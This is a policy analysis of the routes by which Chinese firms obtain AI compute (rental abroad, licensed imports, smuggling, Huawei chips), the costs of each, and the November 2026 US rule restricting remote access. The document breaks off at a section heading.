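A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Large customers with long contracts paid less. For Anthropic, Epoch assumes a 2024 price of $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent (H100e), with a 90% range of $1.50 to $2.50. That comes to $17,100 a year ($13,100 to $21,900). Customers pay for reserved hours even when the chips are idle, so if the chips are used 70% of the time, each H100e-year of actual use costs $24,400.

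OpenAI's spending gives a rough price for cloud compute in 2025. The company spent $16.3 billion on it that year, while its capacity grew from about 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e. If capacity grew steadily, it averaged 1.06 million H100e, and OpenAI paid about $15,300 per H100e for the year, or $1.75 an hour. If most of the growth came late in the year, the average was lower, so the price was higher.

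These are prices for American companies, and a provider may charge Chinese customers more because a new rule could end the contract early. Tencent's deal is the best evidence of what a Chinese company pays. It works out at $80,000 per B200, or $32,000 per H100e, for the whole contract. Tan doesn't give its length, which makes a large difference to the hourly price:

| Assumed contract length | Per B200-hour | Per H100e-hour | Per H100e-year |
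|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $4.57 | $1.83 | $16,000 |
| 3 years | $3.04 | $1.22 | $10,700 |
| 5 years | $1.83 | $0.73 | $6,400 |

Five years is probably too long for that price. The Nusajaya campus cost about $30,700 per H100e to build and equip, so a provider with similar costs would have only about $1,300 per H100e left for five years of electricity, staff and profit. At Nusajaya's power use of 0.81 kilowatts per H100e, electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour would use up that whole amount. A contract of two or three years is more plausible, because the provider could rent out the chips again afterwards. The Japanese provider may also have had lower costs.

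Renting all 1,026,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's figure would cost Chinese companies $11 billion to $18 billion a year, at $10,700 to $17,100 per H100e. Even the low end exceeds SMIC's sales for 2025. The actual rental bill should be lower, because Chinese companies own some of these chips through subsidiaries.

### Does distance rule out training abroad?

Latency, the delay in sending data between China and the foreign data center, almost certainly doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using rented compute for large training runs, though ChinaTalk argues that it probably does. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, but they are all in the same data center. The developer in China only has to send the code and training data and collect the finished model at the end.

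Johor is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen. Light travels through optical fiber at roughly 200,000 km a second, so a round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds, and somewhat more on a real cable route. This delay would badly slow a training run split between chips in both places, but it makes no practical difference to a developer operating a cluster in Johor remotely. It also matters little for inference, since an H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to produce one token for a single user in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model.

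Moving the data is manageable too. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 13 hours. Some developers have instead carried suitcases full of storage drives abroad, according to Tom's Hardware.

Reports of actual training also contradict ChinaTalk's claim. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and TechSpot's sources describe the same practice. The evidence about Moonshot AI is less clear. In July 2026, the company released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using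 such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

Even fairly small rentals can support serious training. At a third of peak speed, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could finish the earlier example run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations in about 110 days, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s could finish it in 17. Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That view is more convincing for much larger runs, or for a company that needs to run many experiments before the final one.

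### Data rules, surveillance and cutoffs

A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle than latency. A company can pretrain a model abroad on public web text without sending any user data out of China. Serving Chinese users from Malaysia, or post-training on their conversations there, is harder because their data would have to leave the country. Compute rented abroad is therefore best suited to pretraining and to serving customers outside China.

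Renting a data center also exposes the customer's work to its operator. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. US law also lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centers outside the US. Those locations give limited protection if the operator is American, but ByteDance still chose Oracle.

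The third risk is losing access. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity for five to seven years, and a change in US rules can end such an arrangement at any time. A company that loses its cluster can keep the models it has trained there. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes. The same 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 21 minutes. The company would lose its capacity for new training runs and for serving foreign users, and perhaps any money it had paid in advance.

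### The rule of November 19, 2026

US officials had for some time considered restricting remote access. In August 2026 the enforcement arm of BIS began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips, although renting them was still legal. Stanciuc reports that the Commerce Department had by then shelved its draft rules, including one that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

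The November rule regulates the chips rather than the rental. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide on applications case by case. A data center that bought its chips for other customers also needs a license before it gives Chinese companies more than that much access, even if it had no part in the original export.

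The threshold is lower for newer chips when measured in H100e. It equals 758 H100s or 200 B300s, assuming a TPP of about 60,000 per B300, based on the 4-bit speed that IFP lists for the GB300. At 8-bit speed, 200 B300s equal only 500 H100s. At a third of peak speed, 758 H100s would take 2.3 years to complete a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Without a license, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute for experiments, fine-tuning and modest amounts of inference, but not enough to train a large model in a reasonable time.

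Splitting a large cluster into smaller sites doesn't avoid the rule if the sites are "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and work as one. A customer might still rent just under the threshold from several unconnected providers. That would work for separate jobs such as inference, but it would work poorly for one large training run.

Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." This is a serious threat to any provider that plans to buy more Nvidia chips, even if the rule can't directly switch off the ones it has.

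The license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. It also makes the requirement harder to enforce, because the same chips can train a language model, and a provider that doesn't monitor its customers can't easily tell which kind of system they are training.

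Separately, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. US-headquartered companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. Oracle could therefore import chips into Malaysia for its other customers without a license, but would need one for chips that serve ByteDance above the threshold. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and stricter chip controls.

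### Is the rule legal, and can BIS enforce it?

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, since Chinese companies already needed licenses to buy the same chips. BIS's legal position seems strongest for new exports. Tan argues that BIS already had the authority to make chip exports subject to conditions on remote access, but had not used it.

BIS's position is weaker for chips that were already abroad, because their owners bought them when its published advice treated cloud services as outside its rules. Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows that advice considerably but doesn't entirely overturn it. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data center projects as "contestable." Stanciuc had noted in August that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud deals at all, because the agency had built its powers around the movement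 of physical goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the threshold and other details may still change.

Enforcement depends mainly on providers knowing who their customers are. A Chinese company can rent through a shell company in another country, hide its location with a VPN, or divide its work among several clusters. BIS already struggles to check physical shipments, according to US Government Accountability Office assessments cited by Tan. Much of the checking will therefore fall to cloud companies, which lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away. However, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales,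 2026) reports that Nvidia has told its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

Very large clusters should be easier to police than rentals of a few thousand chips at a neocloud, which are much easier to hide. A cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips needs a campus that satellites can see, and few companies could pay for one.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority by defining remote access to controlled chips as an export. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, where the new bill was still pending in November. Supporters argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use over a network. Opponents warn that strict checks could push foreign data centers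 toward Chinese hardware, and that US intelligence agencies would no longer be able to see what Chinese developers are doing.

The bill would also cover data centers inside the United States, which the November rule largely leaves out. BIS controls exports, and a sale of chips between companies within the country is not an export. Tan expects restricting only foreign data centers to encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones instead.

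## Which route gives the most usable compute for the money?

Until the November 2026 rule, renting abroad was the best value for training, at about $10,700 to $17,100 a year per H100-equivalent (H100e), including power and the building. Huawei's chips are the best value for running models inside China, at around $10,000 a year, but Huawei can't make enough of them. Smuggled servers cost about as much as the alternatives in late 2025, but by October 2026 sellers were asking several times more.

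In the table below, the yearly cost of a purchased chip is its price divided by an assumed four years of use. This leaves out electricity, buildings and most networking, all of which rental prices include.

| Route | Stock, end of 2025 (H100e) | Yearly flow (H100e) | Hardware cost per H100e-year | Training | Running models | How a buyer can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 80,000 to 150,000 in 2026, then a halt | $5,500 to $9,400 | Good, except the H20 | Very good | Either government stops new sales |
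| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 880,000 from Huawei in 2026 | $5,300 to $18,400 | Possible but inefficient | Good | Memory runs out |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 312,000 to 480,000 in 2025 | $5,800 to $8,800 in 2025; $12,500 to $37,000 in 2026 | Good in large matching lots | Very good | Seizure on the way; no spare parts |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | No estimate | $10,700 to $17,100, all included | Very good | Good for users outside China | The US refuses a license, or the contract ends |
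| Stockpiles | Part of the first two rows | 215,000 in 2026 from stored memory, part of the Chinese total | As in the first two rows | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip | Parts run out or become obsolete |

The highest figure for legal imports assumes that Chinese buyers paid the full 25% tariff that, according to Reuters, the US charged on H200s passing through the country.

The ratings for training and running models reflect what Chinese companies do. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. This may be changing, since Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to power training runs.

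### How the 2.8 million divides

ChinaTalk's supply-side total is the sum of four estimates. Replacing its smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 raises the total by 7%:

| Route | H100e | Share | Share with the higher smuggling figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | 34% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% | 30% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% | 15% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | 22% |
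| Total | 2,842,000 | 100% | 3,050,000 H100e |

Smuggling overtakes legal imports, but the two largest routes stay the same. Smuggling would supply 11% of the total at the low end of Epoch's range and 40% at the high end, where it would be the largest route. Epoch puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's compute because it leaves out rented chips.

The limits of ChinaTalk's 90% range, 1.8 and 4.8 million, are the sums of the four estimates' low ends and high ends. The true total would reach those limits only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the usual rule of adding the squares of the errors would give a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider range is still defensible because the ranges for smuggling and renting depend so heavily on judgment.

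### What the demand-side estimate confirms

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China's AI services and developers need and reached the same figure, about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors did not share their numbers until both had finished.

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Compute that inference uses at any moment | 237,000 |
| Inference chips installed, if 55% are busy at any moment | 431,000 |
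| Chips for training | 128,000 |
| Minimum number of installed chips | 558,000 |
| Total stock, at a 20% utilization rate | 2.8 million |

The training figure starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, which Corvino raises by half because Chinese labs have reasons to understate their compute. Corvino then adds up similar runs at other developers to get 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino assumes that a training chip works four months a year at 80% utilization, or 2,336 hours, so the total would need 128,000 chips.

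The estimate depends almost entirely on the rate used in the last step. A rate of 10% would give 5.6 million H100e, while 30% would give 1.9 million. The 20% figure comes from conversations and commonly quoted ranges, not measurements.

The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but applies it to 558,000 installed chips, which already include idle ones. The compute in use is about 237,000 H100e for inference and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training. Dividing the total of 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

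The evidence from demand therefore supports a minimum of several hundred thousand H100e. It is compatible with a total in the low millions but doesn't independently confirm 2.8 million. It also can't show how the compute is split between routes, because a chatbot answer takes the same computation on a smuggled chip as on a rented one.

### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Grunewald forecast that China would acquire compute equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. That would be enough to train about six models the size of xAI's Grok 4 at once. At 2.5 H100e per B300, it is 800,000 H100e. Applying the forecast's shares to the median total gives:

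| Route | Share | B300-equivalents | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 60% | 192,000 | 480,000 |
| Ascends made in China | 25% | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends from proxy fabrication | 15% | 48,000 | 120,000 |

These amounts differ from the medians for each route, and shares calculated from medians would also differ. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China imports 300,000 H200s and a 40% chance that it imports none. The median is 300,000, but the average is 180,000. The medians of separate routes also generally don't add up to the median of the total, especially when a few very high outcomes are possible.

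The forecast of 480,000 H200s was far too high for chips that Nvidia sold under license. Nvidia's reported revenue implies sales of 80,000 to 150,000, or 17% to 31% of the forecast. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in July.

The US had approved the H200 sales, but Beijing held back the imports. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

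The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $22,000 each, the chips would have cost $13.2 billion, but Nvidia reported at most $3.3 billion in licensed sales over the two quarters. Either most of the chips had not yet been sold to Chinese customers, or the figure is too high. If the chips exist and Chinese companies get to use them, Grunewald's figure will prove too low.

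Grunewald's forecast for Chinese chips was probably too low. Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100e from Huawei alone, more than four times Grunewald's figure. About 380,000 of those would come from the 950PR, which needs no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) puts domestic products at nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year. Combining Epoch's forecast with the licensed H200 sales gives a similar domestic share, 85% to 92% when measured in H100e.

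### Black-market prices in 2026

Smuggled servers became much more expensive during 2026. The table assumes eight chips per server and converts the October prices at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Server | Asking price | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | $29,000 |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $50,000 |
| Mid-2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $55,000 |
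| Mid-2026 | A100 | Up to 600,000 yuan ($82,000) | $33,000 |
| October 2026 | H200 | Over 6 million yuan ($900,000) | $112,000 |
| October 2026 | Blackwell, model not given | Over 20 million yuan ($3 million) | $149,000 |

The first two prices come from Reuters, as reported by Benzinga. The mid-2026 prices come from the Financial Times, as reported in TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* and Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The October prices are the least reliable because they come from one person's account of what sellers were asking.

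A public contract suggests that some buyers paid less. On October 21, Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is 42% below the October server price per chip. The card price excludes the rest of the server, but those parts would not normally cost as much as the $47,000 difference per chip.

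Companies can also rent such servers inside China. In April, a B300 server cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or about $16,300 per H100e-year, which is close to what an H100 rents for in a foreign cloud. At 190,000 yuan a month, the owner of a $1 million server would earn back the purchase price in about three years. Renting also suits companies that don't want Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of US sanctions, which The Standard reports is a common worry.

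### When would a smuggled chip be cheaper than a Chinese one?

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of Huawei's real costs. It asks how much SMIC, Huawei's main foundry, could charge for a wafer before an Ascend 910C cost as much per H100e as a smuggled chip. Rearranging the earlier cost formula gives

break-even wafer price = ½ × good dies per wafer × [packaging yield × (0.77 × P − other costs) − 8 × price of an HBM stack − packaging cost]

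where P is the black-market price per H100e and 0.77 is the 910C's speed relative to an H100. The other inputs are:

- 80 dies per wafer, of which 20%, 40% or 65% work
- two dies and eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks per chip
- $500 for packaging, with 70% of packages working
- $8,000 per working chip for the board, design, software and overhead

The gap between the price of a 910C board in January 2026 and the cost of its package at a 40% yield is about $8,000. Huawei reportedly breaks even at about that yield.

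| Black-market price per H100e | Die yield | HBM at $15 per GB | HBM at $45 per GB | HBM at $150 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $29,000 | 40% | $122,000 | $60,000 | Smuggled chip always cheaper |
| $50,000 | 20% | $151,000 | $121,000 | $13,000 |
| $50,000 | 40% | $303,000 | $241,000 | $26,000 |
| $50,000 | 65% | $492,000 | $392,000 | $43,000 |
| $112,000 | 40% | $838,000 | $776,000 | $561,000 |

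SMIC probably charges up to about $20,000 per wafer. With memory at $15 or $45 per gigabyte, the break-even wafer price is at least three times that in every case shown, and usually more than ten times at the 2026 prices. However, smuggled prices include a whole server. Adding $4,000 per 910C for its share of a server would lower the break-even price by $45,000 per wafer at a 40% yield, which changes the conclusion only for the late-2025 price with $45 memory.

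Ascends compare less favorably for training. Cunningham's training estimate for the 950DT is about 40% below its rated speed, and the same discount would reduce the 910C from 0.77 to about 0.45. With cheap memory and a 40% yield, that lowers the break-even wafer price to $124,000 at the April 2026 black-market price and $18,000 at the late-2025 price. Smuggled chips were therefore about as cheap for training as Ascends in 2025, even if Huawei had sold the Ascends at cost.

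Memory prices could still erase the 910C's cost advantage. If a wafer costs $20,000, the yield is 40% and the black-market chip sells for $50,000, the 910C remains cheaper as long as HBM costs less than $153 per gigabyte. In November, a Shenzhen broker quoted $4,000 for a unit of HBM3E, which is $111 to $167 per gigabyte if the unit holds 24 to 36 gigabytes. The 910C uses an older type of HBM, which may be cheaper.

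### Cost or volume?

Production volume limits the domestic route much more than cost does. A buyer whose alternative is a smuggled server at $50,000 per H100e should be willing to pay up to $38,500 for a 910C. Huawei can make one for about $13,200 with cheap memory, and boards sold for $16,400 in September. Customers had already bought all the available 910Cs by August, and Huawei would make more at that margin if it easily could.

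More spending on wafers would not help much either. Patel and colleagues calculate that Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month, a third of its expected advanced capacity for 2026. At $20,000 per wafer, a year's supply costs $4.8 billion, far less than Chinese internet companies can afford. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that complies with US rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

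Buying more foreign memory would help if smugglers could deliver enough of it. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. The memory would cost over $40 billion and add about 10 million H100e, or roughly $4,000 per H100e. That would be cheap compared with current chip prices, but Epoch considers the quantity implausibly large.

### What the purchase price leaves out

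A chip also needs a server, a network, a building and electricity. The next table adds these costs, using simple, illustrative assumptions. Servers and networks together are assumed to cost $8,000 per H100e, or $4,000 where the chip price already includes the server. Electricity and cooling cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour of computing load, and a building costs $10,000 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years. Owners of smuggled chips replace 5% of them each year at full price, while other owners have a warranty.

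| Option | Hardware | Server and network | Power and building | Failures | Total per H100e-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, September 2026 | $5,330 | $2,000 | $2,930 | Warranty | $10,260 |
| Licensed H200 at $26,000 | $6,500 | $2,000 | $2,010 | Warranty | $10,510 |
| Smuggled B300, late 2025 | $7,250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $1,450 | $10,950 |
| Smuggled B300, April 2026 | $12,500 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $2,500 | $17,250 |
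| Smuggled H200, October 2026 | $28,000 | $1,000 | $2,010 | $5,600 | $36,610 |

The 910C uses about 1.9 kilowatts per H100e, more than twice the 0.81 kilowatts assumed for a B300, but this adds only about $1,700 a year. Financing matters more for expensive chips, since interest at 10% would raise the figures in the hardware column by about a quarter.

The 910C achieves a smaller share of its peak speed in training, which raises its total cost to around $17,400 per H100e-year of useful work. That is slightly more than the top of the range for renting abroad and about the same as for a smuggled B300 in April.

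Switching to Huawei's software costs a small company more per H100e than a large one. If the move takes 100 engineers a year at $100,000 each, it costs $10 million. A company with 10,000 H100e would spend $1,000 per H100e on the move, but one with only 1,000 would spend $10,000 per H100e, which would double its total cost. Ascends are therefore a much better deal for a large company like ByteDance than for a start-up, unless the start-up can use software that others have already adapted.

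Subsidies keep SMIC's prices down, which hides part of the capital cost of chip factories. If a wafer's true cost were $40,000 instead of $20,000, a 910C would cost about $1,800 more to make. That is $2,300 more per H100e, or less than $600 a year over four years of use. The difference may matter to the Chinese state, but it doesn't change which route is cheapest.

Who bears the risk of losing the compute depends on the route. Smugglers generally bear the loss when customs officers seize a shipment, and recover it by raising prices. If they lose one shipment in five, they have to charge 25% more for the rest. Companies that rent abroad stop paying when access ends, unless they paid in advance. Tencent's deal in Japan costs about $32,000 per H100e over the whole contract. If Tencent had paid in full at signing in December 2025 and lost access in February 2027, when the grace period for existing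 rentals ends, it would have paid about $27,000 per H100e-year.

### A lab with one training run

The earlier example, a 400-billion-parameter model, needs a run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At a third of peak speed, that takes about 1,730 H100e-years, so finishing in 100 days requires 6,300 H100e.

| Option | Upfront or total cost |
|---|---|
| Rent abroad for 100 days at $2 per H100e-hour | $30 million |
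| Buy Ascend 910C boards | $228 million |
| Buy smuggled B300 servers at the April 2026 price | $315 million |

Renting gives by far the most compute for the money because the lab pays for only 100 days. A lab that buys chips can use or resell them afterwards, but it has to raise the money up front. The figure for Ascend chips accounts for their lower training efficiency and excludes servers and networks.

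Since November 19, a run of this size abroad has required a license. Without one, the lab's best option is probably to rent inside China. Renting 87 B300 servers for a year would cost about $28 million at the April price, and they could just finish the run in that time. The price has probably risen since, because asking prices for Blackwell servers nearly tripled between April and October. Finding 87 servers in one place may also be difficult.

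### A company serving users

For a company running a chatbot in China, memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed, so dividing a chip's price by its memory bandwidth gives a better comparison than the price per H100e:

| Chip and price | Dollars per GB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|
| H20 at $11,500 | $2.90 |
| B300 at the US price of about $40,000 | $5.00 |
| Ascend 910C, September 2026 | $5.10 |
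| Ascend 950PR, September 2026 | $7.40 |
| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 | $9.30 |
| Smuggled B300, April 2026 | $15.60 |
| Smuggled H200, October 2026 | $23.30 |

Chinese chips are clearly better value than smuggled ones. The smuggled prices include servers, but that explains only a small part of the difference. A Chinese company pays about as much per unit of bandwidth on a 910C as an American company pays on a B300. Bandwidth cost even less on the H20, which helps explain why Chinese companies bought 1.5 million of them. The H20s already in service are worth keeping.

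The RTX Pro 5500 may be the main alternative for companies that can't get enough Ascends. Its average list price in the reported order is about $11,700. Epoch AI puts the memory bandwidth of the related RTX Pro 6000 at 1,600 gigabytes per second. If the 5500's bandwidth is no higher, it costs at least $7.30 per gigabyte per second, about the same as the 950PR, but companies don't have to rewrite their software to use the Nvidia card.

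Beijing's preferences are consistent with this. AsiaOne cites a report that officials offered companies limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. Renting abroad may still make sense for users outside China.

### A military buyer

A military buyer has the least reason to choose by price. Renting abroad would expose the work to surveillance. Chinese chips avoid that, and their supply doesn't depend on a smuggler, so they are the best choice for any system that has to run for years.

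Smuggled Nvidia chips are useful for smaller projects built on existing software. At the price in the Northwestern Polytechnical University contract, 100 H200s would cost $6.5 million, while Ascends with the same total arithmetic speed would cost about $2.1 million. The $4.4 million difference would pay 44 engineers for a year at the salary assumed above, so smuggled chips are cheaper if rewriting the software would take more work than that. The university is on the US Entity List, yet it openly sought two H200s and found a supplier, although the contract notice doesn't show whether the cards arrived.

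## How does the mix change when controls tighten or loosen?

When the United States closes one route to compute, Chinese companies can probably replace only part of the loss within a year, because supply through the other routes is already short. If a rule ended 80% of renting abroad, smugglers and Chinese chipmakers might replace about a third of the lost compute by the end of the first year. Evidence from past rule changes is mostly about prices. A smuggled B300 server cost five to six times as much in November 2026 as in late 2025, but nobody has measured how many chips smugglers moved in 2026.

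### A model of switching between routes

Suppose buyers use the cheapest route first and move to the next when that one reaches capacity. The table uses the yearly costs from the earlier comparison and adds a recent price for smuggled chips.

| Route | Cost per H100e-year | What limits the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | $10,260 | Memory; about 880,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026 |
| Licensed H200s | $10,510 | Approvals on both sides; 80,000 to 150,000 H100e in 2026 |
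| Rented abroad | $10,700 to $17,100 | US licenses since November 2026; about 1 million H100e in use |
| Smuggled B300s | $10,950 in late 2025, about $50,000 in late November 2026 | Servers that smugglers can divert; 312,000 to 480,000 H100e in 2025 |

Real buyers don't all follow this order. A company that needs to train a large model may rent abroad even if Ascend chips are cheaper, and a military buyer may avoid foreign clouds however cheap they are.

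Enforcement can remove capacity from a route, or it can make the route more expensive by adding expected losses. For a smuggler, the second effect is

lowest price = (server cost + transport) ÷ (1 − share of shipments lost) + payment for legal risk

A server with eight of Nvidia's best chips sells for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, according to a Brookings researcher whom the Washington Post interviewed. Shalev (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*, relays this price and the Post's finding that vendors in Shenzhen ask $3 million to $3.4 million. With a server cost of $550,000, and ignoring transport and legal risk, the smuggler's lowest price would be:

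| Share of shipments lost | Lowest price per server |
|---|---|
| 10% | $611,000 |
| 20% | $688,000 |
| 50% | $1.1 million |
| 80% | $2.75 million |

At the November prices, a smuggler could lose four out of five servers and still make money. Seizures are probably far less frequent than that, so they can't explain the price. Either smugglers can't get enough servers, or they demand a lot of money to risk prison.

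The model also shows what counts as substitution. If Huawei sells a chip to a company that has just lost its cluster in Malaysia, but would otherwise have sold the same chip to someone else, China has gained nothing. Only extra supply replaces lost compute:

share replaced = extra compute from other routes ÷ compute removed

### A worked case: closing most remote access

ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote access is 1,026,000 H100e. Suppose that 80% of it, or 821,000 H100e, disappears. The remaining fifth stays because it is under the licensing threshold, has a license or an exemption, or is rented by customers who hide their identities. The three cases below are illustrations, not forecasts.

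| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute removed | 821,000 | 821,000 | 821,000 |
| Extra smuggled chips | 0 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Extra Chinese chips | 0 | 95,000 | 231,000 |
| Share replaced after a year | 0% | 36% | 77% |
| Still missing after a year | 821,000 | 526,000 | 190,000 |

The smuggling cases start from 400,000 H100e a year, which is between the two estimates for 2025. Smuggling rises by half in the middle case and doubles in the high case. In the low case, prosecutions and tighter checks by sellers prevent any increase.

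Huawei's extra output would have to come mainly from the 950PR, which needs no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Making 25% more of them than Epoch AI forecasts for 2026 would add about 95,000 H100e, and making 50% more would add 190,000. The high case also doubles the number of 950DTs with smuggled HBM, which adds another 41,000. More money wouldn't quickly produce many more of these chips, because Huawei was already selling all the 910Cs it could make.

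The average loss over the year is larger than the table suggests. If the extra chips arrive at a steady rate, they are available for only half the year on average, so in the middle case they replace 18% of the compute lost that year.

Extra Chinese chips are also a poor substitute for training clusters. They can help indirectly, because a company can move its chatbot to 950PRs and use the Nvidia chips it already owns in China for training. This works only for companies that have Nvidia chips to spare.

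Higher prices would also reduce demand. At $3.2 million per server, or $160,000 per H100e, the 200,000 smuggled H100e in the middle case would cost $32 billion. Renting all 821,000 H100e costs $9 billion to $14 billion a year. Some companies would pay the higher price, but many would run fewer experiments or train smaller models.

The reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would replace 73% of the loss if they exist and Beijing lets them in. Nvidia's compliant RTX Pro cards could also change the result, but *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that these were running short too.

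### Smuggling as a share of other supply

Grunewald points out that modeling smuggling as a share of other supply gets substitution backwards, because smuggling then falls when another route closes. In ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips equal about 19% of the compute from all other routes. If that ratio were fixed, removing 821,000 rented H100e would reduce smuggling by about 155,000 H100e. In the middle case above, smuggling instead rises by 200,000 H100e.

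A fixed ratio between routes can still hold in some cases, because growing demand can increase the use of every route at once. Smugglers also divert servers from the same supply chain that equips data centers in Southeast Asia, so when more data centers are legally built there, smugglers have more servers to divert and suspicious orders are easier to miss. The ratio fails when a rule closes one route and leaves demand unchanged.

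### The H20 ban of April 2025

The best-known evidence of substitution comes from the Financial Times, which reported over $1 billion in sales of smuggled chips between April and July 2025, after the US blocked the H20. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s.

Legal H20 sales had averaged about 107,000 chips a month, or 16,000 H100e, so China lost roughly 48,000 H100e in three months without them. The reported smuggling supplied almost the same amount when measured in H100e, but much less memory bandwidth, which Chinese companies valued the H20 for. The 24,000 Blackwell chips reportedly smuggled have at most 15% of the memory bandwidth of 320,000 H20s, so they replaced very little of what companies serving chatbots lost.

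It is also unclear whether the ban caused the smuggling. The Financial Times did not have a comparable figure for the months before April. Blackwell servers became available around the same time, and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of B200s from that April. Developers who wanted the fastest chip for training would have bought B200s even if the H20 had stayed legal.

Epoch AI's estimate can't settle this question. Its model assumes that the largest resellers could sell more during the ban than at other times, so a higher volume in those months partly reflects that assumption. Epoch's median of 280,000 chips for 2025 works out to an average of 70,000 per quarter, almost three times the number that the Financial Times documented.

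In July 2025 the US said it would license the H20 again. The model predicts that smuggling falls when a legal alternative returns, and Epoch reports that gray-market demand did seem to drop at first. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, so the legal supply never came back. Epoch doesn't know whether gray-market sales recovered afterwards. The episode suggests that buyers may wait if they expect legal chips soon, but the evidence is thin.

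### Faster chips and the growth of smuggling

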